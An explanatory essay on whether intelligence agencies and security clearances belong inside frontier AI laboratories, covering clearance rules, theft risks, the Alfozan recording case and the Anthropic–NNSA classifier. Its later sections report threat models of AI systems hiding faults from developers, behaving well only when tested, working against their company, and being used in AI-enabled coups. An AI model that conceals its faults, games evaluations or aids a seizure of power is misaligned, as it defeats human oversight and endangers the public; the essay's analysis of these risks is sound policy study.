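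Foreign investment brings further conditions, which depend on how much power the investor has. If a foreign fund owns a small stake with no right to a board seat, a board resolution that keeps it away from classified information may be enough. If it has a right to a seat, the company may need at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director. If the fund effectively controls the company, the government can limit it to a minority on the board, or require it to hand its votes to cleared US citizens who act independently. The company must also report ongoing talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control. A laboratory that raises billions of dollars abroad would have to check each deal against these rules.

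A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to store classified material, along with government-approved safes, vaults or specially built rooms. If alarms protect a room, cleared staff must monitor them, and cleared responders must attend if an alarm comes with visible damage. Notices at the doors warn people that guards may search their belongings. Rooms for sensitive compartmented information (SCI) have to meet a stricter standard. A company can avoid building any of this by sending staff to work on an agency's premises, where the agency's procedures apply.

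The clearance also lets government inspectors into the company. They review its security programme repeatedly, sometimes without warning, and may examine any area or container under its control. During an investigation, the company must arrange private interviews with employees and hand over personnel files on request. The inspectors' job is to protect secrets, and they are not intelligence officers stationed in the laboratory. Still, they have rights of entry that no government tester has under the White House's voluntary scheme for examining models.

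A cleared company must also run an insider-threat programme that gathers signs of a possible threat, including from security and human-resources records, puts them together and reports them to the government. Every cleared employee receives yearly training in spotting and reporting suspicious colleagues. The manual also gives staff hotlines for reporting security irregularities, but these are narrower in scope than a channel for reporting a dangerous model.

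### Why most non-citizens stay outside

Under the manual, companies must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. This includes permanent residents, even those who have worked in San Francisco for fifteen years. Naturalised Americans are eligible, although an adjudicator will look at their foreign ties. The usual justification is that foreign citizens may owe loyalty to another government or come under its legal pressure. That risk is greater for some countries than for others, but Canadian and Chinese citizens face the same initial restriction.

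The main exception is the limited access authorization, which the government may grant when a non-citizen has "unique or unusual skills or expertise" that a particular contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable American is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve it. Leading AI researchers meet the skills requirement better than most people, so the exception could matter more for AI laboratories than for shipbuilders.

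But the access it gives is limited. A British researcher with this authorization might read a Secret document that officials had judged releasable to Britain. She could not read anything marked Top Secret, any intelligence information, or material about how the government secures its communications. The authorization would therefore be of little use for most work at the NSA. Non-citizens also cannot receive temporary eligibility while they wait.

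LawAI concludes that limiting clearances to citizens excludes a significant portion of the AI experts living in the United States. It was writing about emergencies, in which the government might need outside experts within days, but the same rules apply to long-running contracts.

### An illustration: 1,000 staff and a six-month queue

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has 1,000 staff, of whom 600 are citizens and 400 are not. It already has a facility clearance and a secure area, but none of its staff has a personal clearance. On day one it sponsors all the citizens for clearances. Every application succeeds after exactly six months, and nobody gets temporary eligibility or a limited access authorization.

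The secure area is empty on the first day. After six months, 600 people can work there, but the other 400 will remain excluded unless they become citizens.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 work on safety. If 40 per cent of them are non-citizens, like the staff as a whole, 60 safety researchers get in alongside 540 other people, or one for every nine. If 60 per cent of the safety team are non-citizens and the company-wide total stays at 400, the result changes:

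| Group | Staff | Non-citizens | Inside on day one | Inside after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 340 | 0 | 560 |
| Whole laboratory | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 600 |

The secure area now has one safety researcher for every fourteen other people. The citizenship rule weakened the safety team without anyone deciding to do so. The 40 researchers inside cannot discuss the classified work with the 60 outside, who may include the only person who understands a particular kind of fault.

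The six months assumed here is slightly less than the current average for a Secret clearance and two months less than the average for Top Secret. Some applicants would fail or give up, and the ban on stockpiling cleared staff would normally prevent a laboratory from sponsoring all 600. But some people would get access much sooner, through temporary eligibility or because they already held clearances when they were hired. A laboratory could also protect its safety work by sponsoring safety researchers first or by keeping the classified project small. Safety work would suffer most if the laboratory moved its most capable model into the secure area and let nobody study it elsewhere.

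### Who can take a clearance away

A clearance is never permanent. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime atomic-bomb laboratory, lost his in 1954. The responsible agency can suspend or revoke a clearance, and the company must then cut off the employee's access at once, even if it disagrees with the decision. The company may also end an employee's access because her project is over, which does not count against her.

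As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton sets vetting policy for people with access to the most sensitive information. Clayton also runs the White House's AI portfolio, so the same official helps make AI policy and sets the standards the government uses to decide which laboratory employees to trust.

Presidents can also intervene directly. In March 2025, Trump ordered every agency head to revoke the clearances of a list of people, including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026).

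The ordinary appeal stays inside the executive branch. A contractor employee who loses a clearance gets written reasons and can reply, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and appeal an unfavorable decision to a board. Intelligence agencies run their own, less formal process for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). In either case, the employee normally can't do classified work until the process ends, so she can lose her job even if she wins.

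Courts rarely review the merits of clearance decisions because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not decide for itself whether Egan was a security risk. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one requires predicting a person's behaviour, which the agency responsible for the secrets is best placed to do. Congress could provide for fuller review, but it had not done so.

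Judges have since applied the same restraint to themselves. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by a former Homeland Security employee, who alleged that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for disability complaints. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the judges called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", which roughly means that it limits what they may decide but not their power to hear the case. *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, from the advocacy group The Steady State, argues that *Egan* settled a narrow dispute about one board's powers and that people read far too much into it.

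Claims that the government violated the Constitution have a better chance. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, was on Trump's list and sued. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025) reports that a district judge ordered the government to restore his clearance in December 2025 and called the revocation "retribution". The government appealed, and much of the May 2026 hearing was about whether courts could consider the matter, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. Zaid's lawyer stressed that his client had received no notice, investigation or chance to appeal.

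The same judges heard a related case that is closer to a laboratory's situation. Trump had suspended the clearances of lawyers at whole firms and ordered an end to the firms' federal contracts. District judges blocked the orders against four firms, and the appeals panel did not say when it would rule, according to the Associated Press's *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026). One judge asked whether a future Democratic president could revoke the clearance of any lawyer who had represented a Republican. The government's lawyer agreed that no court could review such a decision and said the only remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. On that view, a president who fell out with a laboratory could suspend all of its staff's clearances.

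### What is classified, and what is only a trade secret

Most of what a frontier laboratory guards is not classified. Only an authorised government official can make the original decision to classify information, and the government must own the information, control it, or have produced it or had it produced. The weights of a commercial model that a company trained for itself do not normally qualify, however dangerous the model is. They are a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The company may show them to a foreign employee or an outside safety researcher, subject to export controls and its own contracts.

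Most of the classified material at a laboratory comes from the government. It includes secret documents that officials give to a model, intelligence warnings about theft, and the NSA's benchmark of cyber capability. Text that restates classified information is also classified, so if a model summarises a Secret report, someone has to mark the summary Secret as well.

Even at Los Alamos, which runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, much of the work is unclassified. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that classified weapons systems stay on closed networks, but much of the research around them is unclassified and often done in less restricted computing environments.

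The same model can have both classified and unclassified copies. The copy on the company's servers remains a commercial product. If engineers retrain another copy on classified records, that copy may be able to reproduce them, so it presumably has to stay on the classified network. If a cleared researcher finds a fault in the classified copy, the public version may have it too, but her account of how she found it could be classified.

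Government funding can make a laboratory's work classifiable, since weights trained for an agency could count as produced for the government. Nuclear-weapons information is another exception, because the Atomic Energy Act allows the Department of Energy to classify it even when a private person generated it. If a model derived part of a weapon design from public sources, its output could be classified even though no official had seen it.

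Laboratories could also come under clearance-style controls even if no more of their work is classified. A provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an "AI Security Playbook" to protect advanced AI from theft and espionage. According to ClearanceJobs, the playbook's subjects include protection of model weights, insider-threat measures and clearance adjudications. If laboratories had to apply clearance vetting to their commercial research, and the vetting kept the usual citizenship rule, it would exclude non-citizens whose work involves no government secrets.

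## The case for bringing security services in

People who want security services inside AI laboratories make two arguments. The first is that a foreign state will steal the most capable models unless another state helps to guard them. The second is that a government must learn early what a model can do if it is to have time to respond.

### Stolen models and stolen ideas

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made the best-known version of the protection argument in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He starts from the fact that a finished model is a large file, so a thief who copies it escapes every safeguard that depends on the company's control.

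Aschenbrenner worries most about what would happen if China stole a model that can do AI research by itself, perhaps only a week after an American laboratory built it. Both countries could then set many copies to work on designing better models, and the American lead would vanish. He expects that each side would then skip safety precautions to keep up with the other. He thinks a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin for safety work, but one or two months would leave none.

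This makes secrecy a safety measure, which is why some people who worry about dangerous AI support it. But the argument assumes that the leading laboratory would use its lead to work on safety. American laboratories also compete with each other, and that competition could use up the lead even if no foreign spy got in.

In 2024, he thought "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make training work, needed protection more urgently than model weights, because laboratories were already developing the ones that would matter later. He estimated that stealing them would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, since an employee can memorize them. But he argued that perhaps a few dozen people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough, which is few enough to vet and watch.

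OpenAI had already lost some information of this kind. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) describes how a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Aschenbrenner then sent the board a memo saying that the company was doing too little to keep out foreign states. OpenAI later fired him, so he wrote with a grievance as well as inside knowledge. By his account he was fired over a leak, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. The company said that his security concerns had not led to it, and disputed his description of its defences.

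He predicted in his essay that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and the public evidence does not show whether he was right, because a stolen idea may leave no trace. His description of the laboratories as having almost no background checks or internal divisions is now dated, since OpenAI and Anthropic have added a good deal of both.

### How strong a lock

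Whether companies need help depends on whom they are trying to keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a laboratory at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional criminal looking for an easy target |
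| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate, or an insider |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation |
| SL5 | A leading state's hackers when this theft is their top priority |

The report identified 38 ways of attacking the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, one co-author's security company. A laboratory has to block every route open to its likely attackers, because a thief needs only one. Strong encryption does little good if a bribed administrator can copy the weights after the system has decrypted them.

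Laboratories do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If this guess is roughly right, the laboratories can defend against many criminals but probably not against a determined state.

Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier advised the State Department on AI risk, gave a bleaker account in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). The report relied heavily on interviews, often with unnamed people. Interviews can reveal weaknesses that no company would admit, but outsiders cannot check who said what, or whether the worst stories are typical. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) highlights some of the report's findings. Attackers could paralyse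 a data centre for less than $20,000. Chinese-made parts could give spies a way in, and often have no substitute. Hackers could also reconstruct the architecture of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it.

Only the last of these is clearly a method of theft. An attack that stops a data centre is sabotage, and clearances would not prevent a cheap attack on its power supply. Reconstructing a small model's architecture (its general design) falls far short of copying a frontier model's weights.

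These writers also borrow from each other. Arnold describes the laboratories as the "security equivalent of swiss cheese", a phrase the investor Marc Andreessen had already used in a passage that Aschenbrenner quoted in 2024. In the same passage, Andreessen said he assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. A reader who sees the phrase in several places might easily mistake it for several independent findings.

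### What companies cannot do alone

Aschenbrenner concedes that companies could do much more by themselves. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away a fortune in an hour's conversation with a competitor. He thinks laboratories could probably resist ordinary economic espionage if they copied such firms.

He doubts that a company could protect its weights from a state that made stealing them its top priority. An unnamed security expert told him that China would probably still get the weights even if the company ran a crash programme to secure them, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10 per cent. That is one person's judgement, but few people doubt that a major intelligence service can break into most companies. Russian hackers stole executives' emails from Microsoft, which has far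 more security staff than any AI start-up.

A government can supply several things that a company would struggle to buy:

- **Threat intelligence.** An agency that intercepts a foreign service's messages may learn which laboratory it is targeting, and even which employee. A company sees only the attacks that reach its own systems.
- **Vetting.** Investigators can check an applicant against government records that no private employer may search.
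- **Realistic attacks.** The NSA knows how state hackers work because it employs some. It can test a laboratory's defences with methods that commercial testers may not have.
- **Criminal penalties.** Aschenbrenner lists the power to threaten leakers with prison.

The last advantage is smaller than it looks because stealing trade secrets is already a crime, whether or not the government has classified them. The Justice Department won a conviction against Ding, a former Google engineer who took more than two thousand pages of confidential AI information while secretly affiliated with two technology companies in China. Classification would add penalties for disclosures that can't be prosecuted as theft, potentially including some made in the public interest.

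Aschenbrenner's full list of measures goes well beyond a few cleared security staff. Researchers would work in the kind of secure rooms used for intelligence secrets, be monitored constantly and have less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. Data centres, including those that serve ordinary customers, would have no connection to outside networks and be guarded like military bases.

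Arnold proposes a more selective scheme that would leave low-risk models unregulated. Medium-risk models would face safety evaluations and compulsory secrecy for their most sensitive parts. Only the developers of high-risk models would need government-audited data centres, cleared staff and a new classification system that treated the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. His support is notable because he is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. But his plan would bring weights that are now only trade secrets under government secrecy rules, probably including the limits on foreign staff.

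Aschenbrenner responds to complaints about lost speed by arguing that keeping 90 per cent of American progress is better than having all of it stolen. His argument depends on how much the security measures slow research and how much they reduce the chance of theft, and nobody has measured either.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory is 12 months ahead of its foreign rival, and a theft would cut the lead to one month. Extra security would reduce the chance of theft within the year from 60 to 20 per cent, but any slowdown it causes would shorten the lead by 1.2 months for every 10 per cent of speed lost.

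| Policy | Chance of theft | Lead if no theft | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra security | 60% | 12 months | 5.4 months |
| Extra security, research 10% slower | 20% | 10.8 months | 8.8 months |
| Extra security, research 50% slower | 20% | 6 months | 5.0 months |

On these assumptions, the measures are worthwhile until they slow research by about 46 per cent. If they reduced the chance of theft only from 60 to 50 per cent, the break-even point would fall to about 18 per cent. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore works well for measures that block common attacks without slowing research much. It is weaker for measures that drive out many researchers. Policy researchers cited by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser warned that excluding foreign talent could significantly slow American AI.

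He also argues that delay will make the eventual change harder. If the government waits until a model is plainly a military asset, it will impose all its security requirements at once on an unprepared company. Data centres take years to build, so a laboratory that may need an isolated one in 2029 has to start designing it long before then. Someone who doubts his timetable for AI can still accept this point.

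### The recorder behind the television

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan did the most to make these worries concrete in 2026. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined OpenAI in July 2025, is the engineer charged over the recorder hidden in one of the company's conference rooms. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account below comes mostly from the prosecution.

Around 28 September 2026, he allegedly installed the device behind a television in a room where executives discussed research, product plans and partnerships. OpenAI found it two days later. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the building showed him near it about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI then added a camera, which the FBI says recorded him entering the room and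 checking behind the television.

On 5 October he left a bag in another part of the office. Security staff found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder inside, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). On a chatbot account linked to his wife, investigators also found questions about building a continuous audio recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

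The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

At the bail hearings, prosecutors described Alfozan's Saudi connections. He had exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom, and he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors said a Saudi military official had paid for. In their filing, prosecutors said he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he thought Alfozan might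 flee.

According to a later filing, Alfozan had over 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government (Financial Times reporting, relayed by Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*). He had also repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi officials and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that he uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and transcribed them with AI. His lawyers described him as an over-curious tinkerer and said the government had produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

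In mid-November, however, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of spying or trade-secret theft by Alfozan, and none that he had been working as an agent of another country. On 24 November, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. An engineer may have a legitimate reason to hold such material, so its presence does not prove theft.

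The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. As of late November, no charge alleged that any state had sponsored the recording, but prosecutors said in October that more serious charges might follow.

### Would clearances have prevented it?

A clearance requirement would have kept Alfozan away from classified work altogether, because he was a permanent resident and not a citizen. But the problem was that he could apparently get into this conference room, an ordinary company space, without permission, and a clearance requirement would not have prevented that.

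It would have helped more to run the room like a government secure facility, with strict entry controls and no personal electronics. OpenAI could have adopted these measures without getting security clearances for any employees. It could also have limited what staff could learn from its internal AI tools about meetings they were not attending.

The company's checks worked quickly once the device was in place. But prosecutors say the recordings cover meetings throughout September, and OpenAI says the device was installed around the 28th. If both are right, the checks missed weeks of earlier recording.

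An investigator might well have spotted the risk, because the clearance rules on foreign contacts would have required a man in regular touch with a foreign royal family to explain the relationship. But much of his connection with Saudi Arabia was public, so OpenAI could have learned of it without an intelligence agency. The Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and the country's communications minister had attended a round table that he hosted.

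Federal and California law barred the company from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser explains. A clearance system gives an employer a lawful reason to keep non-citizens out of particular jobs, and some advocates would count this as an advantage. That reason might not have applied to Alfozan for long. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had held a green card since 2020 and was applying for citizenship, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. His naturalisation interview was set for 6 November.

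Ding's case at Google suggests that continuous monitoring is the most important part of the clearance system. He already worked at Google when he began discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, by about June 2022 and within weeks of the first thefts. A background check when he joined could not have found an offer that came later. Continuous monitoring might have found it. A company system that detected uploads of confidential files to a personal account might also have caught him, since his uploads went on for eleven months.

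The government's own record also counts against treating clearances as a cure. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for about nine years while holding a clearance, and passed two polygraph tests during that time. Aschenbrenner himself lists the theft of 22 million clearance files from the US government among the feats of foreign hackers. Those files contained a great deal of information about the people the government had cleared.

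### Learning too late

The knowledge argument would hold even if there were no spies. A laboratory usually knows what a new model can do long before the public does. If the model can break into hospital computers, the government needs to start warning hospitals and helping them repair their systems before it is released. Officials who learn about it from a press release can do little except react, perhaps with the sort of hurried crackdown that Aschenbrenner expects.

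OpenAI's handling of the 2023 breach illustrates what a company may miss on its own. Its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not regard the theft as a threat to national security. They told employees and the board, but not the FBI or any other law-enforcement body. They may have been right, but the FBI might have recognised the hacker's methods from another case if it had been told. When OpenAI found the recorder in 2026, it promptly referred the matter to the FBI, which it could do without having an agent in the building.

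Dangerous capabilities are harder to report than burglaries because company staff may not recognise them. The problem is clearest with nuclear weapons, where much of what separates a harmless physics question from useful help with a bomb is classified. A laboratory's researchers cannot simply write a test for it, because they do not know which details matter and anyone who does is not allowed to tell them.

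Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, found a way around this. Government specialists listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a level of sensitivity that let them share it with Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, that could monitor conversations with its Claude models. It announced the classifier in August 2025 and reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary testing.

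Anthropic reported the accuracy figure itself, and people who want help with a weapon may ask questions that are better disguised than those in the test conversations. Even so, the classifier applied some of the government's knowledge in a commercial product without giving the company the secrets. Anthropic would have had great difficulty building it alone.

It is strong evidence for cooperating with agencies that hold special knowledge, but weaker evidence for placing their officers inside laboratories. The NNSA's specialists mainly contributed a list of indicators, and they could do most of that work elsewhere. A threat that changes every week, such as a model's growing skill at hacking, might need closer contact than one exchange of indicators.

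### Standards and private hires instead

Critics of the protection argument can accept all its claims about the danger and still question why intelligence agencies should be the remedy. A company can instead hire former agency staff, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, and Congress can require every laboratory to meet a security standard.

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how such rules work elsewhere, looking at US security regimes for chemical plants, electricity grids, nuclear reactors, government contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. They counted seven regimes, though their table lists eight. The contractor regime is the one that governs clearances at private companies. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

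The regimes they studied exist because the bodies that set them up did not trust the market to provide enough security. The same reasoning may apply to AI. A laboratory has good reason to protect its own property, but it falls behind competitors if it spends months on security. It also does not suffer all of the harm if a thief uses its model to attack somebody else.

Mitch and colleagues found that the regimes needed four things to work: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to punish failure. When one of these was weak, more companies left gaps in their defences. They then outlined and rated four options for AI.

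| Option | Who would run it | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards for high-risk developers | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling to the government | Federal purchasing authorities | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Each company | Low | Low |

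The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since no AI regime existed for them to measure. They thought compulsory standards had the best chance of defending against states, and would put a civilian department in charge of them. The standards would include inspections, government hackers testing the defences, fines and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would only visit, and none of the four options, as outlined, requires an intelligence officer to work permanently inside a laboratory.

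A regulator could demand, and engineers could build, most of what Aschenbrenner wants, from isolated data centres to multiple approvals for running code. This seriously weakens the argument that the danger of theft alone justifies embedding.

However, standards need a competent body to write and enforce them, and the Commerce Department's existing testing centre has little money. The researchers themselves say that a regime without such a body tends to fail. Congress could fund one properly, but until it does, the expertise on state hackers will remain mostly at the NSA and the other agencies. Strict rules could also favour the richest laboratories, because a small company cannot easily pay for a data centre built like a military base.

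Private hires do not fully replace an agency either. A former NSA officer knows how foreign hackers worked when she left, but she no longer sees new intercepts. Regulators cannot issue standards fast enough to pass on a warning about a current threat. To receive such warnings, a laboratory needs a working connection to the agencies and a few employees with clearances.

Even Mitch and colleagues' lightest option includes sharing intelligence and giving laboratories access to government vetting programmes and test attacks. An agency could provide all three on request, through visits and secure calls. The case for stationing its officers at the laboratory is strongest during an actual attack by a foreign state, when defenders may need help for days or weeks and cannot wait for each piece of information to pass through an official channel.

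## The case against: secrecy and concentrated power

Aschenbrenner finds it reassuring that only a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know the details of a breakthrough. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, is frightened by the prospect of so few people knowing. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts that a few dozen people will have to work out whether the most powerful AI systems are trustworthy, because hardly anyone else will know what those systems can do.

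Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects much of the secrecy around it to come from the companies themselves. Government security staff would add their own restrictions and could also side with executives against anyone who objected.

### Too few people to find the fault

His argument has four premises:

1. A laboratory that builds AGI will hide it for months, because its leaders fear public anger, faster competition and a forced shutdown.
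2. Secrecy leaves a few dozen people to examine the system, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials to decide what to do about their findings.
3. Some faults lead an AI system to conceal the fault from its developers, and a single one of these could be catastrophic in a system more capable than they are.
4. A few dozen people working in a hurry will probably miss at least one.

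He concludes that a secret project will most likely trust a system it shouldn't. He gives rough odds, including about 35 per cent for what seems to be a fully trustworthy system. But his figures add up to only 95 per cent and don't match his own list of categories, so they mainly show how worried he is.

Kokotajlo also expects the White House to be involved, even if a company's leaders have bad intentions. He reasons that if they hide the project from the president and an employee exposes it, the president may shut it down. If they brief the president first and ask for help keeping the technology from China, he will see that employee as a traitor. This is a prediction about motives, and honest executives would also have good reasons to brief the president. Outsiders can therefore infer little about a company's intentions from its request for security help.

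To estimate how much extra checkers would help, suppose a model has a hidden fault and each insider who studies it has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of insiders. Kokotajlo wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to a laboratory's internal models. They would send questions over a network without getting a copy of the weights, so suppose each has only a hundredth of an insider's chance, or 0.01 per cent.

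| Who checks | Each person's chance of finding the fault | Chance that everyone misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 insiders | 1% | 67% |
| 400 insiders | 1% | 2% |
| 10,000 outsiders | 0.01% | 37% |
| 40 insiders and 10,000 outsiders | As above | 25% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that openness is only one way to get more checking. A government could in principle clear 400 people to study the model closely, and in this example they would do better than the ten thousand outsiders. However, the need-to-know rule makes it unlikely that so many people would be given that access.

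The calculation also assumes that people make different mistakes. If the model can recognise a standard test and behave well during it, everyone who relies on that test will miss the same fault. Outsiders are more likely to try something different, which supports Kokotajlo's case. But finding a fault doesn't fix it. Under his proposals the decision-makers would hear from more people first, but he accepts that the same small group would still decide.

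His historical example is the Manhattan Project, where physicists had to judge among themselves whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The example shows how much can depend on a closed group's judgment, but because the physicists were right, it isn't an example of such a group judging badly.

### Whom the model obeys

Suppose the checkers do their job and the model is perfectly obedient. Somebody still has to give it orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a very small group could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

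1. AI will surpass the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy.
2. Because those abilities are dangerous, laboratories and governments will keep them from the public and from most employees.
3. The people at the top will get around the restrictions. A chief executive can demand full access to be more productive, and a head of state or military leader can demand it on national-security grounds.
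4. AI systems will replace many of the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation a coup has always needed, and who could refuse to give it.

In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, only a handful of military officers are cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools. They break into an AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on and make it tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The clearance system keeps the tools away from outsiders, as it should, but the danger comes from the officers it cleared.

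Forethought says that a coup of this kind would require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. The NSA reportedly uses Mythos for offensive work, so the government may already have a restricted hacking tool, but nothing suggests that it could replace the people a coup requires. Less capable AI could still enable lesser abuses. For example, officials could use cheap AI labour to enforce old laws against political opponents whom they previously lacked the staff to pursue. Kokotajlo imagines project leaders who fear a trial over their earlier recklessness and ask the AI how to avoid one.

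The danger would be greater if the government merged the laboratories. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls this judgement very uncertain. Competing companies have the expertise to spot each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it, and a merger would remove that check. A single project could have internal checks, but its leaders could later abandon them, whereas a company can't decide to stop having competitors.

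Forethought is less sure about the effect on security. A single project would get the government's best protection and might have fewer systems to defend. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign states might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks the government could protect several companies instead, but acknowledges that its researchers are not security experts and that their conclusion might change if this proved impossible.

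Forethought itself points out that a government can be heavily involved in AI without merging companies. Stationing intelligence officers at three laboratories would leave the three companies separate but could make them less independent. If one agency helped to vet the staff of all three and supplied their threat warnings, each would have a reason to stay on good terms with it. An engineer who discovered that the agency was misusing a competitor's model might hesitate to say so if her own clearance depended on the same government.

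### Who gets through the vetting

Critics also worry about who would remain. Clearance rules exclude most foreign citizens, and vetting tries to exclude people likely to disclose secrets. If researchers who worry about dangerous AI are unusually common in either group, this screening will remove some of the people most likely to notice a problem and object.

The best-known depiction of this is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It is a scenario, not evidence. It tells the story of an invented company called OpenBrain, and the relevant events all take place in 2027:

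- **February.** China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team.
- **May.** A Pentagon contract gives everyone working on the models two months to get a clearance. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. One spy, who isn't a Chinese citizen, remains.
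- **August.** Wiretaps on employees catch the spy.
- **September.** Researchers find signs that the newest model is working against the company, and circulate a memo.
- **October.** A whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company.

"AI 2027" draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, comments from more than a hundred people and experience at OpenAI. Such exercises show what the players expect officials to do, which may be quite different from what officials would do. The scenario calls its forecasting task impossible and says that uncertainty rises substantially after 2026.

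The plot also gives only limited support to the selection argument. Enough worried researchers remain after the vetting to find the fault, and one is willing to leak it. Losing staff does OpenBrain little harm, because AI does most of the work by then. But the clearance rule fails to remove the last spy, and the public and Congress learn of the danger only through a leak. OpenBrain also doesn't tell Britain's AI institute about the models, because it had agreed to share them before "deployment", which it takes to mean only release outside the company.

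Kokotajlo co-wrote this scenario as well as the essay on secrecy, and Forethought thanks both him and Lifland for reviewing its work on coups. All three sources come from one group of people who talk to each other, so the worries they share are not three independent judgments.

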